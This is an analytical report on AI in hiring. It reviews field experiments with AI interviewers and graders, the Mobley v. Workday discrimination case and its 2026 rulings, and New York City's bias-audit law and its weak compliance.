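| Do two tools reject the same people? | Both tools score every applicant | Scores from both tools, including for people rejected earlier |
| Does a tool change who gets hired? | Vacancies randomly assigned to run with or without it | Which version each vacancy had, and the final result for every applicant |
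| Does its effect depend on another tool? | Vacancies randomly assigned to neither tool, one, the other or both | The same, with the settings of both tools |
| Does the order of the list matter? | Random order for some vacancies | Each candidate's position, and which files the recruiter opened |
| Would rejected people have done well? | A random few move on despite being rejected | Their later results and, if hired, their performance |

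The comparison with four versions matters most for stacked tools, but detecting that one tool changes another's effect takes about four times as many vacancies as detecting an average effect of the same size. Testing every combination of five tools would take 32 versions of the pipeline. A company that hires thousands of people a year for the same job could test a few combinations, but the wholesaler with one graduate vacancy couldn't.

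Letting a few rejected people through is more practical. If the wholesaler advanced 5% of the 80 people its filters reject, four more people per vacancy would reach the next stage, or 200 over 50 similar vacancies. If 20% of them turned out to be good enough to interview, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. This would also give every kind of applicant some chance of passing, which the statistical corrections for having data only on people who passed require.

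An employer that can't randomise could compare people just above a test's pass mark with people just below it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a large difference in how many get hired is probably due to the test. But the comparison applies only to applicants near the mark, and it measures the effect of passing the test with all the other tools still in place.

Isolating one tool's effect requires an identifier for each applicant that all the vendors' systems share, and records of the tool's version, pass mark and weights on the day it was used. The employer also needs data on the sex and ethnicity of the people it rejects, and should keep that data from recruiters. These records still cover only people who applied. They leave out anyone who never saw the advert because, for example, a household-goods company outbid the employer for the ad space.

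## Field experiments that changed one stage of hiring

Several research teams have randomised one stage of a real hiring process, usually the interview. Most of these experiments tested AI that interviews applicants, and only some gave recruiters a recommendation.

### An AI interviewer and human decisions

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits for other firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, of which 67,056 were eligible. 40,103 applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose between the two.

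The human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which had up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. The voice agent told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every condition, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer, without a recommendation from the AI.

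| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |
| Of those who started, still employed after a month | 82.0% | 81.9% | None |

The first three rows count everyone assigned to each interviewer, including the roughly 5% of AI interviews that ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine and the 7% that failed for technical reasons. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviewer led to about ten more job offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later.

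The last row shows that people who started the job were equally likely to last a month in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* mistakenly reports that these people were 6% more likely to stay if AI had interviewed them. The 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up. Still, the extra hires seem to have been no worse than the others. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

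Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it gathered more useful information. It covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters, and human interviews that covered more topics were more likely to be followed by an offer. But human recruiters also ended far more interviews early, for example because an applicant lived too far away. Some applicants whose interviews a recruiter would have ended early may have finished the AI interview, passed the test and received an offer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because changing the interviewer affected both the information gathered and the number of interviews that ended early.

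Google's cloud research programme, the Swiss National Foundation and two University of Chicago programmes funded the work. PSG supplied the data and used a voice agent from a vendor that the paper doesn't name. According to the paper, PSG had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist after the study ended and 17 days before the date on the paper's 2025 version.

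### How applicants reacted

Applicants accepted 92.1% of offers after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, a difference that could be chance. In a survey, the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the company to a friend. Applicants interviewed by AI found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, against 6.0% of those interviewed by a person). Only 14% of those sent the survey completed it, and the 6.0% figure is based on 22 reports.

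Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could interview them at any hour. The procedure may also have encouraged this choice. If remote applicants didn't reply to the invitation, the AI rang them, explained how it worked and asked whom they preferred. In this group 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of walk-in applicants, whom a recruiter asked in person.

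Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had lower test scores than those who chose a human. If PSG had let applicants pick and compared the results, it would have confused the effect of the interviewer with this difference between the applicants, a problem that random assignment avoids.

### How recruiters used the AI's interviews

Recruiters put less weight on an interview when they hadn't conducted it themselves. The table shows how much more likely an offer became when an applicant's score was one standard deviation higher. It covers only walk-in applicants, because recruiters didn't have to record interview scores for remote ones.

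| Score | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, as rated by the recruiter | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |
| English test | 10.8 points | 13.6 points |
| Analytical test | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |

After adjustment for differences such as the recruiter and the job, the drop for interviews is smaller, from 10.0 to 7.1 points. Jabarian and Henkel conclude that recruiters trust an interview less as evidence when an AI conducts it. They support this with their finding that the drop was concentrated among recruiters who said interviews mattered more to them than tests.

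But the ratings may also have been less informative. Recruiters gave AI interviews more middling scores and fewer low ones, so the scores distinguished less between applicants. And a recruiter who has just spoken to an applicant may choose a score that fits a decision they have already made. These figures can't show automation bias, because the AI gave recruiters no recommendation to follow.

Decisions also took longer when people had to review an interview they hadn't conducted. Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median time from interview to decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The AI interviewed people slightly sooner, but the whole process took 22 days instead of 19, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

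### An AI interview before the shortlist

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues tested an AI interview that produced ratings. The recruitment platform micro1 built the tool, and two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company. An advert for a junior software engineering job drew 36,838 applications. The analysis excludes people who applied more than once, leaving 34,493 applicants.

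The experiment randomly assigned 8,957 of them to the usual process, in which a recruiter saw their CV and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. The other 25,536 were invited to a 30–40 minute AI interview. For those who completed it, the recruiter also saw a report with a rating for each skill, an overall score from 0 to 100 and a label showing whether they had passed micro1's threshold. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group for an interview with a hiring manager, who didn't know which group anyone came from.

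The hiring manager passed 54% of the finalists from the AI group (19 people) and 34% of the others (12 people). The experiment is known for this 20-point difference, which is based on only 70 finalists from tens of thousands of applicants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, and a test that reshuffled the group labels gave p = 0.149.

Adjusting for finalists' characteristics, including their CV scores, raises the estimate to 26 points and makes it statistically significant (p = 0.031). But the information recruiters had affected whom they chose as finalists, so the finalists' CV scores partly result from the tool. The unadjusted figure compares the two processes more directly. Some of the gain may also come from choosing 35 people out of a larger group, which accounted for 4.5 points in one of the researchers' simulations and nothing in another.

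The pass rate measures how well the shortlist matched one hiring manager's judgement. It doesn't measure job performance, which the researchers couldn't observe. It also doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting through, because each group had 35 places regardless of its size. micro1's *Quantifying the benefits of AI assisted recruitment* overstates this evidence when it claims that the tool improves "downstream hiring accuracy by nearly a fifth".

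#### The people who didn't finish

The 20-point figure also excludes the 19,133 people, three-quarters of those invited, who never completed the AI interview. Recruiters could have shortlisted them but in practice didn't consider them. Women and more experienced applicants were slightly more likely to drop out, but the characteristics the researchers could see explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

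Five months later, 16% of the non-completers whose LinkedIn profiles the researchers checked had listed a new job, compared with 21% of people who had completed the interview and failed it. Aka and colleagues suggest that completing the interview is partly a sign of how actively someone is looking for work. If so, the process selected for motivation as well as skill, and there were too few finalists to separate the two. The process would also have removed capable people who couldn't spare 40 minutes for an application that would probably fail.

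The interview moved much of the screening work onto applicants. About 6,400 applicants completed it, spending about 4,170 hours in total. Aka and colleagues estimate that recruiters' workload fell from 160 hours to 82, so applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved.

Heavy dropout also occurred outside micro1. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 3,300 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Asking applicants to record answers with no interviewer present reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points, or 53%. A live online interview with a person reduced it by 17 points, though that group had only 94 applicants. The study was funded by the Australian Research Council and used a commercial platform popular with large American companies.

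Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interviews. The platform's AI then rated women higher than professional recruiters did, and shortlists based on its scores had over 10 points more women. An employer that automates both steps could therefore lose women at the interview but favour them in the scoring. These results are consistent with the mild reactions in the Philippines, because every applicant there had to do some kind of interview, so Jabarian and Henkel's experiment couldn't measure how many people an AI interview drives away compared with no interview.

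### Changing only what the recruiter sees

Aka and colleagues also ran an experiment in which dropout can't explain the result. They advertised four technical jobs and kept only the 1,108 applicants who completed the AI interview. They then randomly assigned each candidate to a recruiter who saw either the AI's report or only the CV and its score. Of the 140 finalists, 46% of those chosen with the report passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it (p = 0.034).

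The finalists recruiters chose with the AI's report had lower CV scores but were 25 points more likely to have at least a mid-level rating for every skill. This is good evidence that the report influenced recruiters. It linked to the interview video and transcript, but recruiters typically didn't open them, so they seem to have relied on the AI's ratings without checking the answers behind them.

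In this case the ratings were probably helpful. An independent software developer read 60 transcripts from the larger experiment and agreed with the AI on 96% of judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. In all seven disagreements, the AI had given the higher rating. But the developer could assess only what candidates had said to the AI. A candidate who knew a programming language but explained it badly in the interview would have received a low rating from both.

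The experiment still doesn't show how far recruiters would have followed a wrong rating, because the researchers never varied the rating while keeping the interview the same.

### What random assignment identifies

Each of these experiments measures the effect of changing one stage while the rest of that employer's process stays the same. PSG did very little screening before the interview, required an English test after it, and had enough vacancies for recruiters to make an offer to anyone above a certain standard. All of these could affect the result. A better interviewer would make less difference if the employer had already filtered out most unsuitable applicants. Without an English test, recruiters who distrusted the AI's interviews would have nothing else to rely on.

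The food wholesaler with one graduate vacancy couldn't make 12% more offers, however good its interviews were. It could benefit only by hiring a better person, and PSG's offer rate doesn't measure the quality of hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also warns that a result from one provider, labour market and type of job may not transfer to others.

Even at PSG, replacing every human interviewer could have a different effect from replacing some. During the experiment, the same recruiters handled both AI and human interviews. If AI conducted every interview, recruiters would save more time interviewing but have many more unfamiliar conversations to review.

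### When the tool recommends a decision

An AI interviewer influences a hiring decision through the questions it asks and the answers it gets. Recruiters who distrust the interviewer can still listen to those answers. When a tool gives a grade instead, recruiters can ignore the grade and rely on their own opinion, or accept it without looking further.

Evaluators in Ghana mostly ignored GPT-4's advice. For *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) worked with a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. They randomly assigned 697 applicants to have their essays graded by people, by people with advice from GPT-4, or by GPT-4 alone. The grade determined who could attend a day of interviews and exercises, where the assessors didn't know how anyone had been selected.

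Letting GPT-4 decide alone raised the share of applicants hired by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 15%. Giving its grades to human graders as advice produced no significant improvement, because they overrode the advice in most cases. The graders had to record their own grade before seeing GPT-4's, which may have made them less willing to change it. They were also about 25% less likely to follow the advice when an applicant had used a language model to write the essays, although the grading rules included no penalty for this.

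The non-profit left places empty when it couldn't find enough good candidates, so a more generous grader could also have increased hiring by sending more people to the assessment day. The 11-point difference doesn't prove by itself that GPT-4 was better at telling strong applicants from weak ones. But the comparison shows that an employer can lose a tool's benefit by adding a person who rejects its advice.

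Scores do sometimes influence evaluators. In an earlier field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in assessments that had disadvantaged women, a change many employers would welcome.

A trial registered in August 2026 could show how two such changes interact. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026) describes a plan to randomise both whether applicants receive training in AI and whether AI helps evaluate their CVs. The researchers will also track how well the people hired do their jobs.

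## Mobley v. Workday and the question of who decided

Researchers can measure a recommendation's influence by assigning it at random, but a rejected applicant who suspects the software usually has only the rejection email. Derek Mobley had been rejected more than 100 times when he sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, in February 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression. Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions. The case has produced important rulings on whom applicants can sue, but no court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

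### When a software supplier counts as an employer

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised Mobley's allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He says that he has applied for over 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. His CV shows a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and age. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He was also rejected for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched those of the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

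The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), the court held that his own experience didn't show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging. He filed a more detailed version in February.

On 12 July 2024, Lin let the main claims proceed. US discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing who advances. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she ruled only that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated such a function.

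She contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. She also imagined a supplier that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the supplier was.

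Lin dismissed two of Mobley's other theories. Workday wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself, and he had alleged no facts suggesting that it intended to discriminate. That left disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. The plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity.

Lin found that the number and timing of the rejections made causation plausible, but the number is hard to interpret. At the eight technology firms in Parasurama and Ipeirotis's study, about 15% of applicants passed screening. Someone with a 15% chance of passing each time would have less than a one in ten million chance of failing 100 times in a row. With a 3% chance of passing, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is about 5%. Both calculations assume that the decisions are independent, but a single weakness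 in a CV can lead 100 employers to reject it, and so can a single biased tool.

### What older applicants have in common

On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The claim is a collective action, which people must opt in to, though some headlines called it a class action. More than 15,000 people have opted in. In a class action for damages, the judgment normally binds everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out.

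To belong to the collective, a person must have applied for a job through Workday since 24 September 2020, and Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person. The employer must also have received the result, unless the software rejected the person automatically.

Workday argued that it recommends nobody, so the group had no members. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in a job advert with those in an application and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that an applicant with a "low" match could count as having been denied a recommendation, and left the parties to discuss where to draw the line.

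She excluded applicants whom the software screened only on the employer's own criteria. The food wholesaler's question about driving licences would therefore fall outside the case even if it were part of Workday's software. The wholesaler's score of 81 is harder to classify because, although the recruiter may have set the weights, the software determined which answers counted as evidence of adaptability.

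Lin also held that applicants can seek a court order to stop the practice without proving they would have got the job. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. A claim for damages requires more proof, since no one lost an interview because of a label that a recruiter ignored. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the labels influenced recruiters' decisions, and a court might have to look for it employer by employer.

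In a statement reported by the broadcaster KEYT, Workday accurately called the decision a "preliminary, procedural ruling" based on allegations. Lin said that Workday could ask her to break up the group once the parties had exchanged evidence, and Workday has now made that request.

### The rulings of 2026

In November 2025, Mobley's lawyers asked to add three plaintiffs, along with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. The rulings that followed expanded the case but gave the plaintiffs little of the evidence they wanted.

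On 6 March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not just existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Heather Bussing explains the ruling in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Workday had argued that Congress once considered an amendment explicitly allowing applicants to bring these claims and failed to pass it. Bussing thought this argument was weak, but two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have ruled against applicants on the same question. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If an appeals court eventually sides with Workday, the federal age claim of all 15,000 people could fail regardless of what the software did.

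On 22 June, Lin refused to dismiss the California claims. Workday had objected that some plaintiffs lived elsewhere and applied for jobs outside the state, but Lin found a sufficient connection to California in their allegation that Workday designed and ran its tools from its headquarters there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she also held that under state law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening, even if its customers aren't liable.

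In the same order, Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a new theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because she hadn't given the plaintiffs permission to add either.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler issued the ruling on evidence on 29 May. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that she let Workday withhold its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. The privilege applied even though Workday had said in an AI fact sheet that it tests for bias.

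Beeler also found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controls its customers' applicant data, although some subpoenaed customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. She did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools it sells.

### Did the software reject them?

The plaintiffs allege that applicants could advance only by getting past Workday's algorithms. They cite a statement on the company's website that the software can reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In a brief from March 2025, Workday described a product more like Microsoft Word, which customers buy off the shelf and use as they like. According to Workday, customers can switch off or ignore the AI features, and they can open every application. They can also set up automatic rejections, for example of anyone unwilling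 to relocate, but Workday says the AI never decides whom to reject.

Both descriptions of automatic rejection could be true. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. strongly suggests that no recruiter had just read the application, but the time doesn't show whether the software applied the employer's relocation rule or made its own assessment of the candidate.

In its brief, Workday also challenges the plaintiffs' accounts. Mobley could document or recall only 20 of the jobs. The four people who had joined him by then admitted applying for some jobs they weren't qualified for, and one had got a job at Target through Workday. These admissions make the repeated rejections weaker evidence of discrimination, but they don't show that the tools treated older applicants fairly.

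Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest arguments, made in two filings of 10 November 2026. Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. It argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI assessed them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and offered no opinion on causation.

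The same filings include a comparison that is less damaging to the plaintiffs' case than it sounds. Their declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. Almost everyone who applies for hundreds of jobs gets mostly rejections. Suppose 2% of applications succeed without the AI and 1.6% with it, an impact ratio of 0.8. The rejection rate would rise only from 98% to 98.4%, and detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 17,000 applications with the AI and as many without it. People who join a lawsuit over rejections are also an unusual sample.

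Better evidence would come from the employers' records.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Time of rejection | Whether a person could have read the application first | Whose rule triggered the rejection, or whether the employer had scheduled the email |
| Employer's settings | Which AI features were on, and who set any automatic rejections | Whether recruiters used the results |
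| Label or score for each applicant | Whether some groups got worse results | Whether the results changed any decisions |
| Recruiters' clicks | Whether they opened an application before rejecting it | How carefully they read it |
| Override rates | How often recruiters advanced people labelled "low" or rejected people labelled "strong" | Whether they followed the label or reached the same view independently |
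| Applicants' age, race, sex and disability | The size of any disparity | Which stage caused it |

Low override rates would help the plaintiffs, but they only measure how often employers' decisions matched the AI's recommendations. If employers switched the AI on at different times, an expert could compare selection rates before and after, as Hoffman and colleagues did with the job test. This comparison would be better evidence that the AI influenced decisions, provided the employers didn't change other parts of their hiring at the same time.

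Workday's motion to break up the collective and the plaintiffs' motion to certify the classes are both due for a hearing on 9 March 2027. No decision on them had appeared by early December 2026.

### Which practice caused the disparity

Title VII, the federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, requires plaintiffs to show that each practice they challenge causes a disparate impact. An employer's overall hiring figures usually aren't enough to show this. Under an exception Congress added in 1991, the court may treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff can show that its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis".

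The age law has no such exception. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that workers suing under that law must isolate the specific practice responsible. The largest group in Mobley's case therefore can't use the exception, although those alleging race or sex discrimination under Title VII might.

In 2024, Lin accepted "algorithmic decision-making tools" as a specific enough practice for the case to proceed. Workday now argues that the plaintiffs are challenging three separate products. Candidate Skills Match labels applications, Spotlight measures how well they fit a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for new openings. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them. If Lin agrees, the plaintiffs may need separate evidence for each product, and perhaps for each employer.

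An employer can't defend a discriminatory stage of a selection process by pointing to a balanced final result. The Supreme Court established this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a case about a state agency that used a written test to decide who could compete for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of White candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the White candidates, and argued that these promotion rates were a defense to the claim that the test discriminated.

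The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting some Black candidates didn't make up for excluding others with the test. The agency could still defend the test by showing that it was job-related.

#### Three tools and a recruiter

Suppose an employer uses a questionnaire, a skills test with a pass mark, and a tool that labels the remaining applicants for a recruiter.

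| | Men | Women | Impact ratio of this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 200 | – |
| Passed the questionnaire | 160 | 160 | 1.0 |
| Passed the skills test | 120 | 72 | 0.6 |
| Chosen by the recruiter, who saw the labels | 12 | 12 | 0.6, with women ahead |

The employer selects 6% of the men and 6% of the women. Under *Teal*, the 88 women who failed the test can still challenge it, and the employer would have to show that the test is job-related and necessary. They have no case against the questionnaire, which passed men and women equally.

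Suppose the recruiter chooses 15 men and 6 women instead, so the last stage also favours men. The questionnaire and the test each have their own pass rates, so a plaintiff must challenge each one separately. The label rejected nobody, and the employer's records don't show whether the recruiter relied on it or read the CVs. A woman rejected at the last stage could ask the court to treat the label and the recruiter's choice as one practice.

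The employer could reply that it stored every label, so an expert can check whether women received worse ones. That check would cover the tool's output but not its influence on the recruiter. The plaintiff has to prove that the tool and the recruiter can't be analyzed separately, and an employer with detailed logs will be harder to beat on this point, even if nobody has used the logs to measure influence. The exception might also apply to two tools that reject the same people, since switching off either one changes nothing. An employer could argue, though, that tools with separate logs are separable by definition.

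Employers may find it easier to avoid *Teal* with a label than with a pass mark. Justice Lewis Powell noted in dissent that an employer could make a test score one factor in an overall decision, and that applicants could then win their case only if the overall decisions had a disparate impact. Switching to a label might make little practical difference to applicants. If recruiters follow a "low" label as closely as Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the red crosses, the label works much like a failed test, while the employer can say that a person considered everyone.

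### What federal agencies still enforce

Applicants can no longer expect much help from the federal government with such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley in a 2024 brief. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to rely on disparate impact as little as possible when enforcing civil rights law. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, and in 2026 it moved to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. It still enforces the ban on intentional discrimination, but Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of that kind because he had not alleged any intent.

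The order didn't change the statutes, and people can still bring their own disparate-impact suits, as HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* points out. They generally have to file a complaint with the EEOC first, even if the agency won't pursue it. They also have to pay for the case, or find lawyers who will take the risk, and obtain the records without help from the agency's investigators. Beeler's ruling shows how hard it can be to get those records when the supplier holds the bias tests and the customers control the applicant data.

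### A suit over access to scores

In January 2026, two job seekers in California sued Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, under a law that might give applicants access to some of these records. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and scores how well they suit a job, without telling them or giving them a chance to correct mistakes. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data from candidates and its customers.

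The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers reports used in hiring as well as lending. If Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports" under that law, employers must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a score and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. Applicants can also dispute errors. The plaintiffs wouldn't need to prove discrimination or show which stage of the pipeline caused a disparity, but they would have to persuade the court that a hiring score is legally similar to a background check.

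## Laws that depend on how much the human decides

Mobley's case is about who is legally responsible for a rejection. Some newer laws, including New York City's hiring law, the EU's data protection law and California's privacy rules, impose fewer duties on employers when a person has enough say in the decision. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight.

A hypothetical example shows how these tests differ. A tool marks 500 applications for rejection, and a recruiter who can overrule it spends ten seconds on each. In 83 minutes, the recruiter approves 490 of the rejections (98%) and overrules the other ten. The approval rate doesn't show how much the tool influenced the recruiter, because most of the 500 applicants may be plainly unsuitable. But the recruiter can't properly assess someone's career in ten seconds, even though that is long enough to notice a missing nursing licence.

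### Which tools New York City covers

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The statutory definition, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

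"Substantially assist" could describe almost any ranking a recruiter reads. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed the phrase to three situations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The phrase now applies when the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

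An earlier draft, described in National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, also covered using the output to "modify" a conclusion. Dropping that word mattered because a recruiter who likes a candidate, sees a low score and moves them from fifth place to fifteenth has modified a judgement without necessarily overruling it.

Employers can also easily avoid the weighting test by assigning a tool less weight than another factor. Suppose an employer gives interviews 50% of the weight, a tool 40% and references 10%. The law probably doesn't apply, because the tool doesn't have the most weight. But if interviewers give everyone between 70 and 80 points while the tool's scores run from 20 to 90, the interview can separate two candidates' weighted totals by at most 5 points and the tool by up to 28. The tool's scores will determine most comparisons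 despite having less weight.

The rule also covers only tools in which the computer itself chooses at least some of the inputs or their weights, so it excludes the food wholesaler's question about driving licences. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that screening counts as an employment decision even when a person makes the final choice. But searching a CV database for people who haven't applied doesn't count, so the law wouldn't cover the kind of search Jobindex's recruiters do.

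The ten-second recruiter is a borderline case. The law clearly applies if they look only at the tool's label. If they also glance at the CV, it applies only if the label outweighs everything else, which it probably does, given how little time they spend on the rest. But the employer decides whether the label outweighs everything else, and it can point to the ten rescued applicants as proof that the recruiter considered other factors.

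### What the bias audit measures

For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample's median instead of the selection rate.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would have to publish it, but the law wouldn't require the employer to change or drop the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply. The city's rule also doesn't require employers to offer applicants another selection process, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI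 hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by requesting one.

The median is a poor stand-in for a hiring decision. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out that employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1, meaning that women and men have equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's rate to men's for interviews is 0.25.

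Auditing a score also doesn't show how people use it. An audit would have missed the disparity at the Swedish retailer, which appeared only when managers chose from a proportionate list. The result would be the same whether recruiters followed the scores closely or ignored them completely.

The city's definition is looser for tools that select people. One of its examples counts the people chosen for an interview "after use of an AEDT", the law's abbreviation for these tools. That count could include the recruiter's choices, and then nobody could tell from the audit how much of a disparity came from the tool rather than the recruiter.

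Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 published reports. Several employers can pool their data for one audit, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random.

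More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. There could be more ratios below the threshold, because some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of audits. If all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group the auditor was assessing, up to 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers consider that assumption unrealistic, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

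### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers publish audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They searched in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. Most of the companies in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

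| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers in question were not necessarily all breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for anything. Others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to put them outside the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

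The researchers also contacted employers to check for documents they had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Two employers can use the same model and have different legal duties, depending on how they describe its role. Whether the law applies therefore depends on how much the human decides, which applicants can't observe and employers may misjudge, as the interviews with American recruiters suggest.

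By September 2024 the city had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. In the same article, Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software, described a loophole for companies that can claim some human involvement. However, the rule still applies if a person considers other factors but gives the tool the most weight. In practice, an employer can claim human involvement without anyone checking.

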